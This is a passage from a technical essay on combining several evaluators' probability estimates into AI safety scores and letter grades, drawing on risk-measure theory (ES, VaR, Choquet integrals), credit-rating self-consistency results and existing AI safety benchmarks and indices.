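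A condition between sure diversification and the full axiom covers only mixtures with two possible losses. The event-wise worst case also satisfies this condition. A two-loss mixture's score depends on the probability of one event, which a single evaluator supplies. The score is therefore that evaluator's expected loss, which can't exceed the higher of the two original scores. The mixture of X and Y that scored 0.65 had three possible losses, so the rule could combine P's probabilities with Q's. In *Binary Diversification Characterizes Exact Capacities*, Hartmann shows that a family of such conditions corresponds to only three classes of capacity.

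| Mixtures the axiom covers | Average ES | Event-wise worst case | VaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a certain loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Those with at most two possible losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| All mixtures | Yes | No | No |

The event-wise worst case is therefore much easier to defend than VaR. It can penalise a customer for splitting work between two systems, but it never does so when the split makes the total harm certain.

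## Unanimity, and the order of combining and scoring

The event-wise worst case also fails the simpler test of agreeing with A and B when they both rank one system as safer than another. A expects a loss of 0.071 from the system they assessed and B expects 0.052, so both consider it safer than a system that always causes a loss of 0.08. The event-wise worst case scores the assessed system at 0.089 and therefore ranks it as the more dangerous of the two.

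This violates *unanimity*, which economists call the Pareto principle. Unanimity requires that if every evaluator finds one option safer than another, that option also gets the safer combined score. Scenario-based risk aversion is a weaker form of unanimity because it applies only when all risk-averse judges would agree under every evaluator's probabilities.

The average, median, highest and lowest of the evaluators' expected losses all satisfy unanimity, so unanimity, like scenario-based risk aversion, does not guarantee caution.

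*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) proves a converse for evaluators who share an unlimited loss scale and rank options by expected loss. If a rule respects unanimity, and its score for an option never falls when every evaluator becomes more pessimistic about that option, then the score can depend only on the evaluators' expected losses. The event-wise worst case depends on more than these, because it compares the evaluators' probabilities layer by layer.

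### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Philippe Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that unanimity has no force when people agree for conflicting reasons, which he called *spurious unanimity*. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a backward way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the way of life they value intact. These two expectations about the bridge's effects can't both be correct.

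The same thing can happen with two AI systems. Suppose system X causes a privacy harm if its main users turn out to be consumers and a financial harm if they are businesses. System Y does the reverse.

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the main users are consumers | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loss from the privacy harm | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss from the financial harm | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Expected loss from X** | **0.28** | **0.28** |
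| **Expected loss from Y** | **0.52** | **0.52** |

Both evaluators find X safer, but a regulator who trusts evaluator 1 about the users and evaluator 2 about the harms gets 0.52 for X and 0.28 for Y, which makes Y safer. The evaluators disagree about both the users and the harms, and they rank X as safer only because those disagreements cancel out.

A shared loss scale rules out this kind of cancellation, but evaluators can still agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) gives an example about a central bank, and the same numbers work for AI. Suppose severe misuse requires a model to be capable of an attack and its safeguards to fail. A capabilities specialist gives the first condition a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, while a safeguards specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If both treat the conditions as independent, both give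 severe misuse a probability of 0.09.

Every weighted average of the specialists' probability measures still gives 0.09. But the probability is 0.81 if each specialist is right about their own field, and 0.01 if each is right only about the other's field.

Hill proposes a rule that allows an evaluator to be more confident about some questions than others. It selects the probabilities that depart least from all the reports together, with a larger penalty for departures where the evaluator is more confident. If confidence doesn't vary by question and the penalty is the squared distance, the rule reduces to a weighted average.

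For the two specialists, suppose the penalty for departures in a specialist's own field is nine times the penalty for departures in the other field or on the joint probability. With squared distances, the rule then gives each condition a probability of 0.74 and severe misuse a probability of 0.48. If the penalty on the joint probability is also nine times as large, the probability of severe misuse drops to 0.21. The rule lets a regulator account for each specialist's expertise, but the result depends heavily on the penalties the regulator chooses.

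Evaluators can also agree because each lacks the other's evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this as *complementary ignorance*, a term from later work by Mongin and Marcus Pivato. Suppose a model causes severe harm if and only if it has two particular flaws, each of which independently has a 5% chance of being present. One evaluator tests for the first flaw, another tests for the second, and each finds the flaw they tested for. Each reports a 5% chance of severe harm, so any average is also 5%, but their findings together show that the harm is certain.

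Mongin makes this point with balls drawn from an urn, and uses it to question averaging. His example also suggests letting the evaluators see each other's reports as a remedy. In the two-flaw case, an evaluator who had found nothing would have reported 0, so a report of 5% reveals the other flaw. One exchange is enough here, but Mongin conjectures that harder cases could take any number of rounds. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI have different assignments and different access, so they should compare evidence before anyone averages their numbers.

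### When only the probabilities differ

If evaluators have accepted one list of losses, they disagree only about probabilities. Unanimity then leaves a regulator several workable rules.

If the combined score must be an expected loss under some probability measure, unanimity requires that measure to be a weighted average of the evaluators' measures. Statisticians call this averaging *linear pooling*. The earlier rule, (4a − b)/3, violates unanimity. It gives severe harm a probability of 0, so it ranks a loss of 1 in the event of severe harm as better than a certain loss of 0.005. A and B both prefer the certain loss, since they expect a loss of at least 0.01 from the alternative. A similar pair of losses exists for any measure that isn't a weighted average of the evaluators' measures.

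Linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether the regulator averages the reports before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose an incident has occurred but nobody knows how serious it is. A's probability of severe harm rises to 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 and B's to 0.04/0.10 = 0.40, and their average is 0.225. If the regulator averages the original reports and then updates, it gets 0.025/0.15 = 0.167. The second calculation gives A two thirds of the weight, because A thought an incident twice as likely as B did.

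Yang proves that if a rule must give the same answer both ways in every case and satisfy the two conditions above, it has to follow one evaluator and ignore the rest. But a regulator need not insist on the same answer in every case because, as the example shows, the original reports contain evidence about the evaluators' reliability that the updated ones lack. If the two calculations must match only when the evaluators gave the new evidence the same probability, the rule has to be linear pooling.

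A regulator who is unsure how to weight the evaluators can take the highest result over a range of weights, as a submodular capacity over evaluators does. Yang characterises the general version, which allows any set of weights, and traces it to work by Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011) and Gajdos and Vergnaud (2013), among others. In those studies, each expert can also report a set of probability measures instead of one. With the earlier allowances for unreliability, the highest expected losses are 0.0803 for A and 0.0994 for B. If A's weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the result is highest when A's weight is 0.4, so the combined score is 0.4 × 0.0803 + 0.6 × 0.0994 = 0.0918.

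Evaluators who report ranges may neither endorse nor reject a claim. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, treat this as a form of agreement. Suppose one evaluator puts the probability of severe harm between 1% and 3%, and another puts it between 4% and 6%. Neither endorses the claim that the probability is at most 2%. But if the regulator only has to choose a weighted average of their probabilities, it could settle on 1% and so endorse the claim itself.

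Kurata and Nakamura require the regulator to withhold judgment when every evaluator does. They prove that, with shared losses, this condition holds exactly when, for every combination of the evaluators' probabilities, the regulator's set contains some weighted average of them. For the combination of 3% and 4%, the regulator must therefore consider some value between them.

Bach Dong-Xuan's 2024 work also assumes a common scale of outcomes, according to Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2026). Dong-Xuan combines people's perceptions of ambiguity in a model where they may fear that all their probability measures are wrong.

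### When the losses differ too

The best-known impossibility results concern people who disagree about both probabilities and how good the outcomes are. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if people share probabilities and maximise expected utility, a society that does the same and respects unanimity must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. In 1995 Mongin showed that this fails when people's probabilities also differ. Depending on how strictly society must respect unanimity, either it must adopt one person's probabilities or utilities, or no rule meets the conditions. Mongin explains that the proof requires society to respect spurious agreements as well as genuine ones.

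Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoided this problem in 2004 by requiring unanimity only for choices that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. With that restriction, a society that maximises expected utility averages people's probabilities and, separately, their utilities. The restriction excludes agreements like the one about X and Y, but *Bayesian social aggregation* points out that complementary ignorance remains, since people may agree on a probability only because they lack each other's evidence.

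Caution makes aggregation even harder. Gajdos Preuss, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, prove for a wide class of preferences that aggregation is possible only if society is neutral towards uncertainty, and that the aggregation must then be linear. It follows that the preferences of people who each consider a set of probability measures can't be aggregated, even if they all have the same set.

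For example, two groups might both think that an event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A system causes the first group a loss of 1 if the event happens and the second group a loss of 1 if it doesn't. If each group judges the system by its highest expected loss, which is 0.8, both prefer a certain loss of 0.6. But the average loss across the groups is 0.5 whether or not the event happens. A regulator who averages the losses first and then applies the same rule therefore prefers the system, even though both groups prefer the certain loss.

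Recent results suggest that even small disagreements can make it hard to respect unanimity while taking everyone's preferences into account. Nakamura studies people who regard some probability measures as more plausible than others and who each care about some outcome that matters to nobody else. Unless there is a measure that they all find most plausible, a society that respects unanimity must ignore at least one person. Kurata and Nakamura show that when tastes differ, their condition on withheld judgments can be impossible to reconcile with everyone's tastes, even if everyone has the same set of measures. Two people may withhold judgment for opposite reasons, each relying on a different measure in the set. Kurata and Nakamura's *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) derives workable rules for cases where the probabilities are known and people are unsure only of their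 tastes.

These theorems apply to a regulator who asks developers, customers and the public both how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. The regulator can settle the losses before asking evaluators for probabilities, so that the theorems don't apply to the evaluators' part of the problem. It must still resolve the dispute about losses by other means, but evaluators have no special authority on that question.

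### Why the order matters

Van Oosten and Wang distinguish two ways to handle several probability measures. A regulator can calculate a score under each measure and then combine the scores, which we call *scoring first*, or combine the measures into a single distribution of losses and then score that, which we call *combining first*. For A and B with equal weights, the two orders give the same result for some scores but not for others.

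| Score | A | B | Average, scoring first | Average, combining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.0615 | 0.0615 |
| VaR, worst 10% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ES, worst 10% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| ES, worst 20% | 0.355 | 0.26 | 0.3075 | 0.3075 |

The ES of the averaged probabilities is 0.55, which is higher than either evaluator's own ES. The averaged probabilities are 0.025 for severe harm and 0.08 for serious harm, so the worst 10% of cases includes all of the severe harm and 0.075 of the serious harm. The average loss in those cases is (0.025 × 1 + 0.075 × 0.4)/0.10 = 0.55.

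Scoring before combining uses the worst 10% of A's cases and the worst 10% of B's. B has only a 0.06 probability of serious or severe harm, so minor harm makes up the rest of its worst 10%. Some of A's serious harm falls outside its worst 10%. Combining before scoring replaces B's minor harm with this leftover serious harm from A, so in effect it uses the worst 14% of A's cases and the worst 6% of B's.

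ES can only stay the same or rise when this happens, because it is calculated from the worst split and an equal split is always available. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) describes this property as concavity in the probability measure, and notes that weighted averages of ES at different levels have it too. VaR lacks this property. If A's weight is 0.4, for example, combining first gives a VaR of 0.1, which is below the weighted average of 0.16. Combining first also can't push VaR above both evaluators' values, although it does this to ES. If both evaluators say that losses exceed some level in at most 10% of cases, the average of their probabilities is also at most 10%.

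*Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) compares averaging probabilities to throwing a die to decide which model applies. This differs from diversification, which lowers risk. The earlier coin toss between two systems was the same kind of randomization, and it raised ES.

The two orders always give the same result if the evaluators agree on the distribution of losses. They also do so for expected loss and for the expected value of any function of the loss, because these are linear in the probabilities. ES is linear over part of its range. Both evaluators put the chance of any harm at no more than 20%, so ES for the worst 20% is five times the expected loss, and the order makes no difference. For the worst 10%, the cut-off falls between the probabilities that A and B give to serious or severe harm (0.15 and 0.06), and that layer accounts for the whole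 gap of 0.06.

Concavity also helps explain a discouraging result in *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025). The paper considers a planner who worries that everyone's probabilities are wrong and who may adopt any set of weighted averages of them. The planner always ends up with one person's probabilities. A shared loss scale doesn't prevent this, because the paper's method for restoring aggregation requires people's tastes to differ.

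The planner chooses the beliefs that give the highest welfare, which for a safety score means the lowest score. When a score is concave in the probabilities, no weighted average of the evaluators' probabilities can score lower than the lowest-scoring evaluator's. With ES for the worst 10%, the planner would pick A's beliefs, which give 0.46. A safety regulator has no reason to choose the most reassuring beliefs, so it need not accept this conclusion.

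### Worst cases in either order

The order of combining and scoring can also change the score when a regulator takes the worst case instead of an average. In the earlier comparison of ES scores, scoring first gave 0.52 and combining first with the event-wise worst case gave 0.64.

Van Oosten and Wang prove that combining with a capacity and then scoring gives the same result as taking the highest score over some set of probability measures if and only if the capacity is submodular. For a submodular capacity, a single measure in the core matches the capacity on every layer of the loss, so that measure gives the combined distribution. With the earlier allowance of 0.05 for an unreliable B, for example, the regulator gets 0.928 whether it applies ES to the capacity or takes the highest ES among the allowed measures. The event-wise worst case isn't submodular, so the regulator can't defend the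 resulting score as the highest over a set of measures for every loss.

*Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2022) combines models into one distribution that is at least as risky as each of them. It characterises VaR and ES by the cases in which this distribution's score equals the worst-case score. If "at least as risky" means that the combined distribution makes a loss above any given level at least as likely as either evaluator does, the result is the event-wise worst case again, for which the two orders give the same VaR but not the same ES.

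A less demanding version requires only that every risk-averse judge find the combined distribution at least as bad as A's and as B's. The least risky distribution that meets this requirement assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.04 to losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, respectively. Its expected loss is 0.071, the same as under the worst-evaluator rule. Its ES is 0.56, the highest ES under any weighted average of A and B. The regulator can therefore combine the distributions before scoring them without the excess caution of the event-wise worst case.

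### Choosing an order

Scoring first respects unanimity if each evaluator judges by ES, but combining first may not. Here, both evaluators give the system an ES below 0.53, so both prefer it to a certain loss of 0.53. Combining first gives the system an ES of 0.55, which ranks it below the certain loss. A regulator who chose the certain loss on that basis would want to reverse the decision after learning which evaluator was right, whichever one it was.

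A defender of combining first can reply that this agreement is spurious, because A and B accept the system for different reasons. A thinks severe harm is very unlikely, and B thinks serious harm is very unlikely. Someone who gives each evaluator an even chance of being right can't rely on either reason, so for them the correct ES is 0.55. The 0.49 figure leaves out their uncertainty about which evaluator to believe.

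Each order also has practical advantages. Scoring first requires only one number from each evaluator and keeps the disagreement visible, while combining first produces a distribution that the regulator can reuse for any score. Van Oosten and Wang find combining first simpler as an account of how people think, since a bet on Ellsberg's urn needs one judged probability instead of 61 separate evaluations, but that advantage is small with two evaluators. Scoring first can also be harder to extend beyond expected utility. *Aggregating and evaluating ambiguity in decision models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, finds that the smooth ambiguity model, a popular rule that scores first, doesn't generalise satisfactorily to other ways of evaluating risk.

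If the regulator can defend its weights, it should combine the evaluations before scoring them, because the weighted average then represents its own beliefs and ES should reflect all of the uncertainty in them. If it can't, it has no basis for 0.55 or 0.49. The higher of the two evaluators' scores, 0.52, doesn't depend on the weights, but it is an upper limit only if one evaluator is right about every deployment. If A is right about some customers and B about others, the ES across all customers could be as high as 0.56.

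## Letter grades and the self-consistency axiom

Many people who rely on a safety score will see only a grade. A *rating criterion* uses fixed cut points to turn a score into one of a few ordered grades. Cut points at 0.05 and 0.20 give three grades. The average expected loss of 0.0615 for A and B gets grade 2, the middle one, and so would a score of 0.19.

For bonds, the underlying score is mainly default probability (the chance of any loss) at Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and expected loss at Moody's. *A Theory of Credit Rating Criteria* (Guo, Kou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agencies adapt these scores to several economic scenarios. S&P's grade depends on the most severe scenario that a security can survive without a loss. Moody's takes a weighted average of the expected losses under low, medium and high correlation between the underlying loans, with weights of 0.7,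 0.2 and 0.1.

### Cutting a debt into layers

An issuer can sell one debt as a senior layer and a junior layer, with the junior layer absorbing losses first. Suppose a $100 debt has a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 0.5% chance of losing $30, and the junior layer absorbs the first $25 of losses. The grades below are in S&P's notation and use as upper limits the agencies' target default probabilities and expected losses listed by Guo, Kou and colleagues.

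| Security | Face value | Chance of any loss | Grade by default probability | Expected loss | Grade by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole debt | $100 | 1.5% | A | 0.25% | A |
| Junior layer | $25 | 1.5% | A | 0.90% | BB |
| Senior layer | $75 | 0.5% | AA | 0.03% | AA |

If grades are based on default probability, an issuer can split A-rated debt into a junior layer rated A and a senior layer rated AA. The junior layer starts losing money exactly when the whole debt would, so it keeps the A however thin it is. If grades are based on expected loss, the senior layer can get a better grade only if the junior layer gets a worse one.

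Some buyers look only at the grade and pay a fixed price for each one. Guo, Kou and colleagues prove that, with these buyers, cutting the debt into more layers never reduces the issuer's total revenue under default probability, and that the most profitable arrangement uses as many different grades as possible. If the debt can be cut into at least three grades, and the two criteria agree about every possible senior layer, the maximum revenue is strictly higher under default probability than under expected loss. With only two grades, the maximum is the same under both criteria.

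To estimate the gain, they updated a 2009 model by Michael Brennan, Julia Hein and Ser-Huang Poon with market data from after 2010. For a firm worth 100, splitting its debt into layers gained 13.27 under S&P's grades and 1.47 under Moody's.

Other buyers use the grades to work out what the issuer knows. The *information gap* is the amount by which they then overvalue the debt. It can't exceed the width of the widest grade when grades are based on expected loss, but it can be much larger when they are based on default probability. In one example, the issuer knows the exact loss and buyers know only that it averages 0.1. The gap approaches 0.9 for the worst debts, because the issuer can always sell a senior layer with the top grade and a junior layer with the bottom grade, whether the loss is mild or severe. However, the model assumes that buyers learn nothing from where the issuer makes the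 cut, whereas a real buyer would probably be suspicious of a junior layer covering 95% of the debt.

Cutting the loss into layers also lowers a score based on the chance of any incident. Under A's probabilities, that chance is 0.20. If someone cuts the loss in the example at 0.1 and 0.4 and grades each layer separately, A's chances of a loss in the three layers are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.01. Their average, weighted by layer thickness, is 0.071, which is A's expected loss. The cuts therefore reduce the score by almost two thirds without changing the system.

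### The self-consistency axiom

In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, in an idealised market, dividing up the claims on an asset doesn't change their total value. Guo, Kou and colleagues build their axiom on this idea. Let p be a rule that gives the price of a security per dollar of face value. A rating criterion is *self-consistent* if at least one price rule meets three conditions:

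- A security that loses at least as much in every state never costs more.
- A security with a better grade always costs more.
- For a debt with face value M, cut at K, M × p(whole) = K × p(junior) + (M − K) × p(senior).

Expected loss passes, because 1 minus the expected loss is a suitable price. In the example, the whole debt is worth $99.75, and the layers are worth about $24.78 and $74.98, which add up to the same amount apart from rounding.

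Grading by default probability fails the self-consistency axiom when there are three or more grades. Suppose a safe security costs 1 and one that always loses everything costs 0. A security that is certain to lose 0.001 divides into a junior layer that always loses everything and a safe senior layer, so it must cost 0.999. It also gets the worst grade, because its chance of a loss is 100%. Any security with the middle grade must therefore cost more than 0.999. The same argument works for any smaller certain loss, so the middle-grade security must cost at least 1. This contradicts the requirement that it cost less than the safe security, which has the best grade and costs 1.

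This contradiction can't arise with only two grades, because there is no middle grade. A pass mark based on the chance of any incident is self-consistent, using 1 minus a suitable VaR as the price.

Guo, Kou and colleagues' main theorem is that a rating criterion is self-consistent if and only if its grades come from a Choquet integral. They define the score of a loss as the amount by which it lowers the price of a safe security. Under the third condition, the score of any loss is the sum of its layers' scores, each multiplied by the layer's thickness. Cutting the loss in the example at 0.1, then the remainder at 0.4, gives the layer-by-layer sum that defines the Choquet integral, where an event's capacity is the score of a loss of 1 in that event. A loss with infinitely many possible values lies between two losses with finitely many values, which can be as close together as we like, so the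 formula extends to every loss. Conversely, 1 minus a Choquet score is a price rule that meets all three conditions.

Schmeidler's theorem requires scores to add for all comonotonic losses, but this theorem only requires them to add for the layers of a single loss. It also holds for any capacity, so it covers evaluators like A and B whose measures overlap. The event-wise worst case and VaR are both self-consistent but fail risk aversion and diversification, so the axiom does not rule out those faults.

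Self-consistency also doesn't remove every gain from cutting a security into layers. Suppose a security has a 5% chance of losing everything and a 10% chance of losing a tenth of its value. Its expected loss is 0.06, so it gets grade 2 when the cut points are 0.05 and 0.20. If the issuer cuts it at a tenth of its value, the senior layer has an expected loss of 0.05 and gets grade 1, while the junior layer has an expected loss of 0.15 and keeps grade 2. The cut raises the grade of nine tenths of the security without lowering the grade of the rest.

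Guo, Kou and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can still gain under expected loss. They prove only that, with at least three grades, creating as many grades as possible is no longer always the best strategy. For example, a sure loss of 0.04 already has grade 1, and cutting it at 0.02 creates a junior layer with grade 3.

### Evidence from the loan market

After the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, issuers of securities backed by company loans increasingly paid only one agency to rate the lower layers. This let Guo, Kou and colleagues compare the two criteria, using deals from 2011 to 2019 in which S&P and Moody's both gave the top layer their highest grade. Issuers used only S&P for the lower layers in about 460 of these deals, only Moody's in 102, and both in 142. Across the whole market, Moody's was the sole rater of slightly more lower layers than S&P, so S&P's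 lead in these deals doesn't simply reflect a larger market share.

The theory also predicts more grades per deal under S&P. Deals that used only S&P for the lower layers had 5.27 different grades on average, against 5.04 for Moody's. After adjusting for size, Moody's-only deals had about 0.18 fewer grades than deals that used both agencies, while S&P-only deals showed no significant difference.

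These findings fit the theory, but Guo, Kou and colleagues rightly call them preliminary. They could not observe the issuers' gains, because issuers usually keep the lowest layer instead of selling it. Issuers may also have preferred S&P for reasons unrelated to its criterion, such as its fees. Buyers did demand nearly the same interest for a given grade from either agency, as the theory assumes, with differences of roughly a tenth of a percentage point at most.

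### Recovering a score from its grades

A grade contains much less information than a score, but the grades given to every loss can together determine the score exactly. Guo and colleagues prove this for scores that are monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous, which include all Choquet integrals and the worst-evaluator rule. Two different scores of this kind must grade at least one loss differently, whatever cut points they use, provided at least one lies strictly between 0 and 1.

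Suppose a regulator publishes only whether a system passes or fails. Someone who could have any hypothetical losses graded would first try losses that are the same in every state and find that the result changes at 0.10. They would then halve every loss in the example and add a constant to the loss in every state, increasing it until the system failed. If the constant was then 0.0645, the halved losses would score 0.10 − 0.0645 = 0.0355, and the original system would score twice that, 0.071.

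As a result, law invariance, risk aversion, pooling monotonicity and diversification, as well as their scenario-based versions, hold for the grades exactly when they hold for the score. A regulator can't hide a fault in a score by using only a few grades. In the earlier coin-flip example, the event-wise worst case gave 0.53 to the less risky loss and 0.5 to the riskier one. Multiplying both losses by 0.195 changes these scores to 0.103 and 0.0975, so with a cut point at 0.10 the less risky system fails and the riskier one passes.

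Together, the two theorems imply that the worst-evaluator rule isn't self-consistent, although neither paper discusses this. If its grades were self-consistent, they would also come from a Choquet integral. A complete set of grades has only one underlying score in this class, so the worst-evaluator rule would itself have to be a Choquet integral. It isn't one for A and B, because their loss curves cross. A gives a higher probability than B to losses above 0.1, and B gives a higher probability than A to losses above 0.4. The same problem arises for any two different atomless measures, because some possible loss has curves that cross.

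This failure matters less than the failure of default probability. The worst-evaluator rule is subadditive, so the layers' total score is never less than the score of the whole. A regulator who only wants to stop developers from improving their scores by cutting the whole into layers can keep the worst-evaluator rule and require subadditivity instead of self-consistency.

### State-dependent expected utility

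Savage's sure-thing principle leads to a different class of rating criteria. Under this principle, if two systems cause the same harm in some states, that harm should not affect which system is safer.

ES violates the principle. Suppose an event has a probability of 10%. If it happens, system X always causes a loss of 0.5, while system Y has a 40% chance of causing a loss of 1 and otherwise causes none. If neither system causes any loss outside the event, their ES scores for the worst 10% of cases are 0.5 and 0.4, so Y rates as safer. If both cause a loss of 0.5 outside the event, X still scores 0.5 but Y scores 0.7. The ranking reverses even though nothing changed within the event, which is the only place the systems differ. A defender of ES could reply that this is deliberate, since the extra harm changes which cases are the worst 10%.

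*State-dependent expected utility* satisfies the principle. It applies an increasing function, which can differ from state to state, to the loss in each state and then takes the expected value. When two systems cause the same loss in some states, the terms for those states are equal and cancel when the systems are compared.

Guo and colleagues prove that a score can belong to both this class and the earlier one only if it is an expected loss under a single probability measure. Positive homogeneity requires each state's contribution to double when its loss doubles, which rules out any curved function. A regulator who wants a more cautious score than an expected loss must therefore give up either the sure-thing principle or the common scale of scores and losses.

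The two classes overlap more in their grades than in their scores. For example, the first class includes the score m that makes the average of (loss − m)³ zero. The second class includes a score that uses the average of (loss − c)³, where c is a fixed cut point. Since m is at most c exactly when this average is at most zero, both scores can give the same pass-or-fail grades.

For the second class to satisfy diversification, the function for every state must be convex. Scenario-based risk aversion also requires all the states within a scenario to share a function. Pooling monotonicity allows one exception, an additional penalty for losing everything, which can vary between states. A pool loses everything only if every item in it does, so adding items can't make this penalty more likely.

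Morningstar uses its convex function for all states. Guo and colleagues compared its measure with one that weights weak, normal and strong economic periods by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They ranked four American index funds every month from 2016 to 2025, using the previous three years of returns. QQQ, a fund dominated by technology shares, usually ranked first under both measures. But from late 2022 to early 2025, it dropped sharply in Morningstar's ranking, sometimes to last place, while its rank under the other measure was more stable. Guo and colleagues suggest that many of its losses came in strong economic periods, which their measure weights less.

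The comparison shows that the choice of weights can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is more useful to investors. State-dependent functions also offer less to an AI regulator than to a fund. A fund's loss is an amount of money, so its importance has to be judged separately, whereas a regulator who thinks an outage is worse during an emergency can assign it a higher loss in that state.

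### How existing schemes grade AI

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, it grades a system by comparing the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's standard with that of a reference model. The reference model combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses a combination of automatic safety evaluators to judge the responses.

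| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |

If every violation is equally bad, the percentage is an expected loss. With a fixed reference, it then satisfies self-consistency, risk aversion, pooling monotonicity and diversification. If some violations are much worse than others, the percentage is the default probability of a single response. A system that is occasionally rude could then get the same grade as one that occasionally helps build a weapon, if both count as violations.

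The cut points also move whenever the reference changes. A system with 2% violating responses is Fair if the reference has 1% and Good if the reference has 2%. Anyone comparing grades from different years would need the percentages as well.

MLCommons grades each type of hazard as well as the whole system, which partly makes up for the missing severity weights. Suppose a benchmark tests ten hazards equally and the reference has a 1% violation rate on each. A system with a rate of 4% on one hazard and 0.5% on the other nine averages 0.85%, so it is graded Good overall but Poor on the hazard with the 4% rate. A regulator can require a minimum grade for the most dangerous hazards.

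Seven experts reviewed nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators grouped into six domains such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert gave each company a letter grade in each domain and decided how much weight the indicators deserved. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

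These grades describe companies' practices, not the harm their systems cause in each possible state, so risk aversion, pooling, diversification and self-consistency don't apply. The average satisfies monotonicity and unanimity, because a company that every expert scores higher than another also gets the higher average. But it gives the step from F to D the same weight as the step from B to A. It also hides disagreement, since three experts who give an A, a C and an F produce the same average as three who all give a C, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

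A letter grade can depend more on the cut points than on the evidence. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 for a C+. If the six domains count equally, one expert raising one domain's grade by one step adds about 0.007 to the overall score, so three such changes would have restored the C+.

Developers' own risk levels are the hardest to compare with the theory, because nobody can check whether levels without numbers satisfy the axioms. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Its reviewers recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. They also found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

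If a developer assigned levels by the worst harm a model could cause, however unlikely, the score would be the maximum loss. That score meets every rating axiom, but it doesn't reflect safeguards that reduce a risk without eliminating it.

### What a layer could be for an AI system

Insurance offers the closest parallel to a layered debt. Guo and colleagues designed lightning bonds that each cover a layer of losses, and the one for Kansas covers annual losses between $1.88 million and $7.42 million. Insurers could divide the liability for an AI system in the same way, with one covering losses up to 0.1, another those from 0.1 to 0.4, and a third the rest.

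Under the worst-evaluator rule, the three insurers' premiums would total 0.089, while a single insurer covering everything would charge 0.071, so the developer would have a reason to buy all its cover from one company. With the event-wise worst case, the total would be 0.089 either way. Self-consistency is a useful requirement here because the way insurers share a risk should not by itself change its price.

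A developer might submit components of an AI system, such as a chat model and a coding agent, for separate grades. Unlike the layers of one loss, the harms from two components may occur in different states, so self-consistency doesn't require the components' scores to add up, and the relevant axiom is subadditivity.

A developer can gain by splitting a system into components even when the score is self-consistent and coherent. Bond grades use the loss per dollar of face value, so a bond doesn't get a better grade for being small. A component of an AI system has no face value to divide by. Suppose the chat model and the coding agent have expected losses of 0.03 and 0.04, and the best grade requires at most 0.05. Each component gets the best grade, but the whole system, at 0.07, does not. A developer that can choose which grades to publish has even more to gain. A regulator could prevent gains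 from splitting by grading only the whole system or by dividing the 0.05 among the components before anyone assesses them.

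## Whether the axioms' premises hold for AI systems

A theorem about scores holds for any losses and probabilities, including those of an AI system, but the reasons for wanting a score to satisfy an axiom are harder to apply to AI. A lender expects a larger pool of loans to be safer because loans default partly for separate reasons. A regulator needs a comparable reason before expecting a larger pool of AI models to be safer.

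Bonds and AI systems present similar rating problems, but the case for transferring the axioms also needs five premises:

1. Harms share a scale on which adding and scaling make sense.
2. Splitting work between two systems averages their losses.
3. Deployments form a pool of similar items that are independent once we know some common factor.
4. The probabilities don't change because somebody measures or publishes them.
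5. Caution about unknown probabilities stays reasonable as new evidence arrives.

When one of these premises fails, the theorems remain true, but usually an axiom no longer describes anything that happens in a deployment, even though it still holds for the numbers.

### Adding and scaling harms

Bond losses are amounts of money, so two losses of $10 make a loss of $20. Harms from AI range from leaked data to mass death. Giving serious harm a loss of 0.4 and severe harm a loss of 1 implies that five serious harms are as bad as two severe ones. Some people believe that no number of data leaks is as bad as an irreversible catastrophe. Giving a leak any positive loss is inconsistent with that belief, because enough leaks add up to more than 1. Translation invariance is also odd here, since it involves adding 0.05 to the loss in every state, including one where the worst has already happened.

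Developers seem to recognize this difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) is low, but makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats.

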